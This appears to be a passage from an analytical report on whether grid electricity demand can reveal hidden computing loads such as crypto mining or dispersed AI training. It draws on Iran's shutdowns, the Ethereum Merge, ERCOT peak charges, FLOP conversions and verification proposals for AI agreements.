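The war is the main difficulty in interpreting the drop in Iran's electricity demand. People left Tehran, and shops, offices and factories closed over the same days. The drop was about 6% of Iran's mean load, and New York's morning demand fell by 6 to 9% when schools and offices closed in 2020. Closures alone could therefore have cut Iranian demand by as much as the shutdown appeared to.

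To save power, the government had already shortened working hours and made Thursdays a day off from May 10. A comparison with early May would therefore include the effect of those measures, while a comparison between weeks in June would not.

### The 2026 shutdowns

Iran's next long shutdown began on January 8, 2026, without the same military conflict. The government cut off the internet during mass protests and a violent crackdown, as Prakash (2026) describes in *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation*. Traffic fell to near zero in about 45 minutes, according to Internet Society (2026) data.

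The parliament's research center used this shutdown to estimate mining load. It found that average demand between 3 and 5 a.m. was about 930 MW lower a week after the shutdown than before it, according to IRIB News' *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارزها؛ سالانه ۱.۵ میلیارد دلار هزینه برای کشور*. Those hours suit the comparison because most shops and offices are closed and miners run all night. But protests had started in late December, so the period before the shutdown was already somewhat disturbed.

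A 930 MW change is 2.3% of a 40 GW mean load, which is close to the limit of detection. The one-week threshold is 770 MW if the analyst knows the normal level exactly. Comparing one week with the week before raises the threshold to about 1,090 MW because both averages are uncertain. IRIB did not mention a temperature correction in its summary, and a change in the weather could have added to the drop or hidden part of it. Other equipment that depends on the internet may also have drawn less power.

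The center's second method does not use grid data. It starts from Iran's estimated hash rate at the end of 2025, 10 exahashes per second (10 billion billion attempts), and divides by the speed of one machine:

$$\text{load} = \frac{\text{hash rate}}{\text{hash rate per machine}} \times \text{power per machine} = \frac{10 \times 10^{18}}{13 \times 10^{12}} \times 1.5 \text{ kW} \approx 1{,}150 \text{ MW}$$

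The figures of 13 trillion attempts per second and 1.5 kW are for an older machine, and the formula implies about 770,000 of them. If Iran's machines were on average three times as efficient, the same hash rate would take less than 400 MW, and most of the 930 MW drop would need another explanation. The estimate of Iran's hash rate is also uncertain because miners can hide their location.

Still, the two methods agree reasonably well, and the center put mining at 930 to 1,200 MW, excluding machines with satellite internet. If miners also drew that much in June 2025, the remaining 1,200 to 1,470 MW of the June drop, at least half of the total, came from something else. Wartime closures could easily explain it. Alternatively, some miners may have stopped or switched to satellite connections before January.

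*Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports another shutdown from February 28 to May 26, 2026. Another war was under way, so any change in demand would be as hard to interpret as in June 2025. Iran's hash rate fell to about 2 exahashes per second after that war. On the center's assumptions, this means mining load fell by about 900 MW. *Santraller vurulunca İran 50 milyar TL kar eden gizli para makinesinin tuşuna*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, claims that the end of mining freed about 1,000 MW, but it gives no grid readings.

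The official estimates of Iran's mining load vary about fourfold:

| Estimate (MW) | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| 930–1,200 | parliament's research center, 2026 |
| about 2,000 | Mohammad Allahdad of Tavanir, July 2025 |
| 3,750 | Alireza Salimi, a member of parliament's presiding board, 2026 |

The highest estimate comes from Tabnak's *رمزارزها، برق ایران را استخراج میکنند؟*. If it were right, the January shutdown should have cut night-time demand by several thousand megawatts, more than twice the higher one-week threshold, unless most miners had stayed online. Allahdad later became head of Tavanir and adopted the center's figure of 1,200 MW when responding to its study, according to Mehr News Agency's *ماینرها ۸.۵ میلیارد کیلوواتساعت برق را بلعیدند*.

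Opponents of the government also used the January data. Gooya News' *قطع اینترنت دست مزارع غیرمجاز بیتکوین را رو کرد!* (2026) claims that demand fell by 1,300 MW while the world's bitcoin hash rate fell by 10%, and takes this as proof of huge state-run mining farms. The 10% fall does not fit the research center's figure of 10 exahashes per second for Iran. Even in 2022, when the worldwide hash rate was about 220 exahashes per second, that would have been less than 5% of it.

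Officials and their critics each had reasons to prefer a particular number. Blaming illegal miners shifts responsibility for blackouts away from the government. IranWire quotes an activist in the mining sector who doubts that ordinary people could obtain enough power for so many machines.

Iran located the machines without using national demand data. Tavanir's staff traced 39% of their finds to reports from the public, 25% to other agencies, 15% to field inspections and 13% to workers in the electricity industry. The remaining 8% came from all other methods, including data mining. The research center recommends combining load patterns, unexplained network losses and internet traffic, because comparing customers' consumption alone is not enough.

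Unexplained losses should help detect illegal cryptocurrency mining in Iran. A Tavanir official told the news agency ISNA, in an interview reprinted in Kayhan's *«استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز» عامل ۳۰ درصد از ناترازی برق کشور*, that more than 90% of illegal miners take power without authorization. Stealing 1,000 MW would widen the gap between supply and billed sales by about 2.4 percentage points on a 40 GW grid. If normal losses vary by 0.2 points from year to year, annual data could reveal thefts of about 200 MW.

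### Ethereum, September 2022

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, stopped using mining on September 15, 2022, in a change called the Merge. It replaced miners with validators, who need very little computing power. This is the closest known case to a dispersed load of ordinary computers, because most Ethereum miners used graphics cards. The date of the change was also known in advance.

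CCRI's *The Merge* (2022) estimates that the Ethereum network drew 2,565 MW worldwide before it stopped mining, or 22.9 TWh a year. CCRI, a research company, wrote the report for ConsenSys, an Ethereum software company, and based the estimate on the network's hash rate and the efficiency of the cards that could mine at a profit. *Ethereum Merge*, by CCAF, the Cambridge center that also tracks bitcoin mining, estimates that the network's electricity use fell by 99.99% on the day of the change.

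Neither estimate comes from grid readings, and no grid operator is known to have reported a drop. Whether an operator should have reported one depends on where the miners were. If all 2,565 MW had been on the 100 GW grid, a test would have needed about four days of data to detect the drop. But the miners were scattered, and many kept their locations secret.

The Ethereum mining load in PJM can be estimated from the US share of bitcoin mining, which was 35.1% in the figures available in late 2021. CCRI expects bitcoin and Ethereum miners to settle in similar places because both look for cheap power. Applying the same share to Ethereum would put about 900 MW of its mining in the United States. If that load was spread in proportion to electricity demand, PJM had about 22% of it, or some 200 MW.

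The second estimate starts from the White House's figure that cryptocurrency mining uses 0.9 to 1.7% of US electricity, or roughly 4 to 8 GW (Schwartz, 2022, *U.S. crypto operations consume as much electricity as home computers*). Ethereum used about half as much energy as bitcoin, so it would account for about a third of their combined load, and PJM's share of the Ethereum load would be roughly 300 to 560 MW.

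Both results are below PJM's 30-day threshold of 930 MW. Detecting a 200 MW drop would take about 650 days, and a 560 MW drop about 80 days, even if the forecast's bias never changed. With the 0.5% bias uncertainty assumed earlier, neither drop would ever be detectable. The effect in Iran would have been smaller still, since the research center's earlier study estimated that home Ethereum mining there probably drew less than 12 MW, about 0.03% of the grid's load.

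The change was also less abrupt than the network's own figures suggest. About 23% of former Ethereum miners were still mining other currencies a month later, according to figures quoted by DSHR's Blog. Some of the electricity also moved to bitcoin mining. The blog's calculation takes pre-Merge bitcoin power as 100 units and Ethereum's as 50:

1. About three quarters of Ethereum mining stopped, which removes 37.5 units.
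2. Bitcoin's hash rate rose by about 20%, which adds 20 units.
3. The net reduction is 17.5 units, or 35% of Ethereum's previous consumption.

The second step is probably too large because it assumes that all of the rise in bitcoin's hash rate used extra power and happened because of the Merge. An analyst quoted in the same post notes that fewer miners were cutting back as the weather cooled. Luxor Technologies, a mining company, attributed only about 4% of bitcoin's computing power to the shift from Ethereum. Replacing the 20 units with 4 gives a net reduction of 67%.

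A widely repeated claim was that the Merge would cut world electricity consumption by 0.2%. World consumption was about 27,000 TWh a year, so a cut that size would be 54 TWh. CCRI's estimate implies a cut of 0.08%, and the net reduction after other mining increased was perhaps 0.03 to 0.06%.

The claim is easier to support with the much higher estimate by Alex de Vries, who runs the website Digiconomist. He put Ethereum's electricity consumption at about 78 TWh a year, or 0.29% of the world's. He calculated this from miners' income, assuming that they spend nearly all of it on electricity at $0.10 per kWh. Ethereum miners earned about $22.2 million on September 6, 2022, which would buy 222 GWh, or about 81 TWh over a year at the same daily rate. CCRI prefers its own method because it starts from the network's measured activity. Two other estimates based on measured activity are close to each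 other, at about a quarter of de Vries's.

Grid data could in principle help choose between the estimates. De Vries's figure implies a PJM share of about 680 MW by the first method, which would take about two months to detect if the forecast had no bias. If a carefully frozen model showed no drop, that would be evidence against his figure. But the result would also depend on where miners lived and how many of them switched to other currencies, so PJM's data alone could not settle the question.

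### Peak charges in Texas

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already knew the size of the cryptocurrency mining load on its grid, which it recorded at about 3,700 MW in February 2025 (Butler 2025, *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*). These miners switch off for a few hours when doing so saves them money, and in summer they do so mainly because of the way Texas charges for its high-voltage network.

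A large customer's share of ERCOT transmission costs depends on its average demand during the previous year's *four coincident peaks* (4CP), the 15-minute intervals with the highest system demand in each of June, July, August and September. A miner that normally draws 100 MW but shuts down in three of those intervals pays as if it drew 25 MW.

Nobody knows the official interval until afterwards, so miners have to guess. TheEnergyMag's *Texas’ Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026) describes two early-June days when Luxor told its customers to cut power, although a higher peak could still have come later in the month. If enough miners shut down at the expected peak, the highest demand can occur at another time. Grid Status' *Predicting Coincident Peaks in ERCOT’s 4CP Program* notes that batteries and solar power make the timing even harder to predict.

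The highest load of summer 2025 was 83,878 MW on August 18, in the hour ending at 5 p.m. Woodfin and Collins (2025), in *Summer 2025 Operational and Market Review*, a presentation to ERCOT's board, estimated what it would have been without cuts:

| | MW |
|---|---|
| Actual load | 83,878 |
| Reduction by cryptocurrency miners | 3,151 |
| Other reduction in response to the peak charge | 1,501 |
| Estimated load without reductions | 88,530 |

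The miners' reduction was 3.8% of the actual load. ERCOT's day-ahead forecast error averaged 2.3% in April 2020, which would be about 1,900 MW at that load. The miners' cuts alone would have exceeded that error by 1,200 MW.

However, an analyst with only the demand data could not reliably have found the miners. A 2.3% average error implies a standard deviation of about 2,400 MW, so the threshold for one day's peak hour is about 6,000 MW, nearly twice the miners' 3,151 MW reduction. The analyst would need about seven such days in a row. Averaging over all 24 hours would make detection harder here, because a 3,151 MW cut lasting four hours lowers the daily average by only 525 MW.

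The cuts are also hard to identify because they occur on the hottest afternoons, when weather causes the largest forecast errors. A forecast that was too high because of a temperature error would look much like a cut. ERCOT could estimate the cuts because it tracks the large sites separately.

ERCOT's operators also forecast the cuts. Butler describes models that ERCOT retrains daily to predict the behavior of large flexible loads, mostly miners, up to seven days ahead. He says that for the peak charge the models should predict when the market expects the peak, because miners respond to that expectation even when it is wrong.

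Known loads can still disturb a forecast. For its summer 2025 peak forecast of 87.5 GW, ERCOT assumed that large flexible loads would cut their consumption by 50% (Woodfin, 2025, *2025 Summer Operations*). On August 18 the miners' reduction equaled 85% of the load ERCOT observed in February, or about 73% if another 600 MW had connected by then. A 50% cut from the February load would have been 1,850 MW. The actual cut was 1,300 MW larger, and that difference is four times the draw of the million computers.

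The January 2026 winter storm shows the opposite risk, of attributing too much to computers. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Data Centers, Crypto Miners Reduced Power During Storm* (2026) reports that miners and some data centers voluntarily cut their use, and that ERCOT lowered its live demand projection by 13% after the storm began. Even if the projection had been only 70 GW, a 13% cut would be 9,100 MW, more than twice the entire mining load ERCOT observed the previous February. Most of the revision must have had other causes, such as weather, cuts by other customers or an initial projection that was too high.

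Outside Texas, few grid operators have such detailed records of miners. EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) estimates that mining uses 0.6 to 2.3% of US electricity, or about 3 to 10 GW. The range is this wide even though the industry includes publicly listed companies and sites drawing hundreds of megawatts.

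## Converting the threshold into computing capacity

Demand data give the size of a hidden load in megawatts, but limits on AI training are usually set in arithmetic operations. The standard unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs performed per second. A megawatt supports about ten times as many FLOP/s in a modern data center as in home computers, so the analyst has to assume a type of machine before converting.

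### From megawatts to operations per second

The conversion has four steps:

1. Subtract network losses from the measured load, because operators measure load on the supply side. EIA's *How much electricity is lost in electricity transmission and distribution* puts US losses at about 5% for 2018 to 2022, so 1,000 MW on the grid delivers about 950 MW to customers.
2. Subtract the power that never reaches the chips doing the arithmetic, such as power-supply losses and cooling.
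3. Subtract from each machine's draw the power it would have used anyway while idle, because that power was already part of the normal load.
4. Multiply the remaining power by the number of operations that the chips perform per joule. A watt is one joule per second.

This estimate assumes that a desktop computer draws 300 W at the outlet and that 200 W of this reaches a mid-range graphics card, which performs 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. These are round numbers. Of the 950 MW at the outlets, about 633 MW would reach graphics cards, which together would perform 9.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

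The idle draw raises this estimate. If the computers would have been on anyway, idling at 60 W, each one adds only 240 W to the grid. The 950 MW then comes from 4.0 million computers instead of 3.2 million, and their combined speed is 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. In one formula,

$$C = \frac{P\,(1-\ell)}{p - p_0}\,f$$

where P is the measured load, ℓ the share lost in the network, p a machine's draw at the outlet, p₀ its idle draw and f its speed. Overhead doesn't appear separately because p already includes it. An analyst who subtracts overhead and then also uses the whole machine's efficiency counts it twice.

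### Heat from computers in homes

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. In a cold month this heat replaces some of the heat from the home's heating system, and in a hot month the air conditioner has to remove it. The table shows how much one 300 W computer changes the load on the grid, assuming that a heat pump or air conditioner moves three units of heat for each unit of electricity.

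| Home and season | Change in heating or cooling load (W) | Net change in load (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Winter, electric resistance heaters | −300 | 0 |
| Winter, heat pump | −100 | +200 |
| Winter, gas furnace | 0 | +300 |
| Mild weather, no heating or cooling | 0 | +300 |
| Summer, air conditioning | +100 | +400 |

In a home with resistance heaters, the thermostat cuts the heating by the amount of heat the computer adds, so the grid load doesn't change. In a home with a gas furnace, the heat saves gas instead, and the computer adds its full 300 W to the grid load.

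Suppose the million computers are all in homes. Of these homes, 20% have resistance heaters, 20% have heat pumps and 60% burn gas, while 80% of all the homes have air conditioning. The computers add 220 MW on a cold day and 380 MW on a hot one. An analyst who divided each figure by 300 W would estimate 730,000 computers in January and 1.27 million in July.

This seasonal effect can be larger than the correction for network losses. Because of it, a constant computing load doesn't add a constant amount to grid load, which complicates the test for a flat profile. The conversion is most reliable in mild weather, when PJM's forecast errors are also smallest.

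### One gigawatt on three kinds of machine

How much computing 1 GW supports depends on the hardware. An *H100-equivalent* is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-center AI chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares proposals for verifying AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, or 1 kW each.

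The table divides 1 GW by each machine's power draw, leaving out network losses, idle draw and heating. A month is 30 days of continuous work at the rated speed.

| Machine | Draw of each | Number for 1 GW | Rated speed of each (operations/s) | Combined speed (operations/s) | Operations in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalent, with overhead | 1 kW | 1 million | 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
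| Desktop PC | 300 W | 3.3 million | 3 × 10¹³ | 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Phone | 5 W | 200 million | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²⁸ |

Newer data-center chips do more computation per watt. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will have a capacity of about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and its developer plans a 1.2 GW campus. That implies about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s per gigawatt, 70% more than the figure in the H100 row.

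The estimate in the PC row may be too low if the owners have high-end graphics cards. *Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, describes a training run on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Its figures imply an average of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per machine, four times the assumed speed. At 300 W per PC, 1 GW would then supply 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but this is probably an upper limit because high-end cards usually draw more than 300 W.

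The phone row probably overstates what phones can do. Its speed is Epoch AI's rating for the AI chip in Apple's 2024 iPad Pro, a tablet. Ratings for such chips usually count low-precision operations, which are easier to perform than the 16-bit operations in the H100 figure. Few phones could sustain that speed for hours on 5 W without overheating. Epoch AI calculates that one such iPad would need 400,000 years to train Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model, and adds that memory limits would probably make the training impossible.

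The number of devices is also a plausibility check. On a 100 GW grid with 30 million homes, 3.3 million PCs would be one for every nine homes. PJM serves about 67 million people, so 200 million phones would be about three per person.

A million H100-equivalents would be hard to assemble unnoticed, because they would make up about 5% of the world's supply. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Running at the same time, those chips would draw about 1 GW, which is close to the 30-day threshold of 0.93 GW on a single 100 GW grid. If they were spread over several grids, the load on each would be well below that threshold.

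### Comparison with legal limits and frontier training runs

Training runs use only part of a chip's rated speed because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the share at 30% for a large current data center. The next table uses this share to show how much load a 90-day training run of a given size needs. It assumes that dispersed PCs could work together as efficiently as chips in one building, which they can't yet do.

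| Training operations | What the figure refers to | Load with H100-equivalents (MW) | Load with desktop PCs (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 0.4 | 4 |
| 10²⁵ | Ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues; EU AI Act | 4 | 43 |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 43 | 430 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 210 | 2,100 |
| 10²⁷ | Bans proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre | 430 | 4,300 |

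The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. California's 2025 law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so work on phones' low-precision chips would count. Neither law bans training above its threshold.

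The proposed bans come from four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Scher and colleagues would also monitor training runs of 10²² FLOP or more, while Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, would require licenses for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more.

On the 100 GW grid, the threshold for detecting a sudden load after 90 days is 0.54 GW if the forecast has no bias and 1.35 GW with a bias uncertainty of 0.5%. None of the H100 loads reaches 0.54 GW. Among the PC loads, only those for Grok 4 and the 10²⁷ limit would be detectable. Violating the 10²⁵ limit would take about 43 MW of PCs, a seventh of the power the million computers draw.

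Frontier training runs become easier to detect in demand data as they grow, and Epoch AI estimates that their size grows about fivefold each year. At that rate, a run one year after Grok 4 would take 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Completing it in 90 days would need about 1 GW of H100-equivalents or 11 GW of PCs.

Some proposals limit computing speed instead of total operations. Miotti and colleagues would ban anything above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which corresponds to 10 MW of H100-equivalents or 100 MW of PCs. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, and 1 GW of PCs would just reach it. Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of 16 H100s, equal to about 530 PCs drawing 160 kW. That load is far below what any system-level test can detect.

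### How much of the capacity one training run could use

The machines in a training run have to exchange results constantly. In the simplest method, each machine holds a copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to work out how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. The machines then average their proposed changes and repeat the process, often hundreds of thousands of times.

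Home connections are far too slow for sharing every training update. Epoch AI assumes a typical upload speed of 60 million bits per second and calculates the time for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, sending and receiving one update would take about 8 days. Training took about 235,000 updates, so the whole run would last about 5,000 years.

Two methods reduce the traffic. Machines can take many steps between exchanges, and they can send only the largest changes, in compressed form. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) used both to train a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet links. Each group of machines took 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only one in every 64 values, using 14 bits for each instead of 32. That cuts the traffic per exchange by a factor of 64 × 32/14 ≈ 146, to about 2 GB, which a typical home connection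 could upload in about four and a half minutes.

The resulting model did about as well as models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. About 20 participants took part, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*. Each needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips to hold the whole model, so the experiment provides little evidence about PCs.

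Splitting the model itself among the machines removes the memory limit, because each machine holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. Agora's 330 machines trained a model this way for 40 days over internet connections, joining and leaving throughout, at 63% of the efficiency of a comparable H100 system. This is the best evidence so far for training on consumer hardware, but at 300 to 500 W each, the machines together drew only 0.1 to 0.2 MW.

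In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a test by his company, Macrocosmos, of a model with 100 billion parameters. The model ran on 48 single chips in five US data centers, at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The chips' typical upload speed was 856 million bits per second, 14 times that of a home connection. Macrocosmos stopped the test after two days to save money, when it had processed 1.1 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read). At the test's average speed, processing the 1.1 trillion tokens in Covenant-72B's training would have taken almost four years. Cruz leaves consumer machines to future work.

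The table compares these runs with Grok 4. Where a source gives no total, the figure comes from the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The exception is Agora, whose figure is an upper limit based on the machines' rated speed over the whole 40 days.

| Run | Machines | Training operations | Grok 4's total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
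| Covenant-72B | about 160 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Agora | 330 machines, mostly consumer | up to 1.4 × 10²³ | 3,600 or more |
| Orion-100B | 48 A100s | 7 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |

Adding machines also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which groups of machines worked separately between exchanges, and going from one group to eight was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that loss repeated with every further eightfold increase, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a single data center. For 3.3 million PCs working as separate units, the factor would be about 19. In a month, 1 GW of PCs running at 30% of rated speed would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this would be equivalent to only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of ordinary training. The extrapolation goes far beyond the evidence, but it suggests that a dispersed load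 would produce a much weaker model than its power draw implies. Such a run could still cross legal limits, because they apply to the number of operations performed.

The total computing power that such projects can attract is also limited. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a record 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. At the efficiency assumed here for desktop PCs, such a network would draw only about 24 MW. The million computers would be twelve times as fast, and their load would still be too small to detect within a month.

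Epoch AI finds that internet-based training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect this within the decade, because it doubts that internet-based training networks can attract enough machines.

Companies can also link several large sites by fast fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. Each of those sites would be large enough to appear in a register of large loads. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of training from community training over the internet.

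Some AI work needs much less communication between machines. To make INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines, mostly to produce sample answers with an existing model. A smaller group of machines used those answers to train the model further. Producing the answers took four times as much computing as the training. Machines that only run copies of a finished model would need to communicate even less, so a dispersed load could do more of this work than its limits for training suggest.

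### Power data in verification proposals

Researchers have proposed using power data to check compliance with an AI agreement, mostly at the level of a single building. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They suggest that an inspector could convert measurements of the energy reaching a data center into an approximate number of operations. They caution that coarse measurements may catch only large violations and that the conversion needs more research.

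Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include monitoring of power consumption. They ask how small a site can be before each method stops working:

- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site draws about 10 MW around the clock. A utility would see this load, but there are 335 to 1,325 other data centers of at least that size worldwide, along with cryptocurrency mines, smelters and other plants that run continuously.
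- At 1,000, the site draws about 1 MW, like a large hospital or cold-storage warehouse.
- At 100, it draws about 100 kW, like many of the millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents at one site. That figure rests on a single study of satellite images, in which a program found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The 10 MW limit is about a hundredth of the 30-day threshold for a whole 100 GW grid.

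Other proposals rely less on detecting power use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer to track AI chips from the factory, because few companies make them and hidden data centers may be hard to find. They call it "likely difficult" to infer what chips are doing from their power use. They also warn that distributed training could let several sites of about 5,000 chips share one large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

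Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose placing power meters inside known data centers to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing done there. They also aim to rule out hidden data centers and "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". Their proposals cover uses of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months, so these checks would miss training spread very thinly over machines without such chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

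Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis and leave open whether such hardware could be used to break an agreement. If it could, 330,000 PCs would match the rated speed of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The PCs would together draw 100 MW, ten times as much as the data center, but this load would be spread over hundreds of thousands of meters and would be about a ninth of the 30-day threshold for the whole grid.
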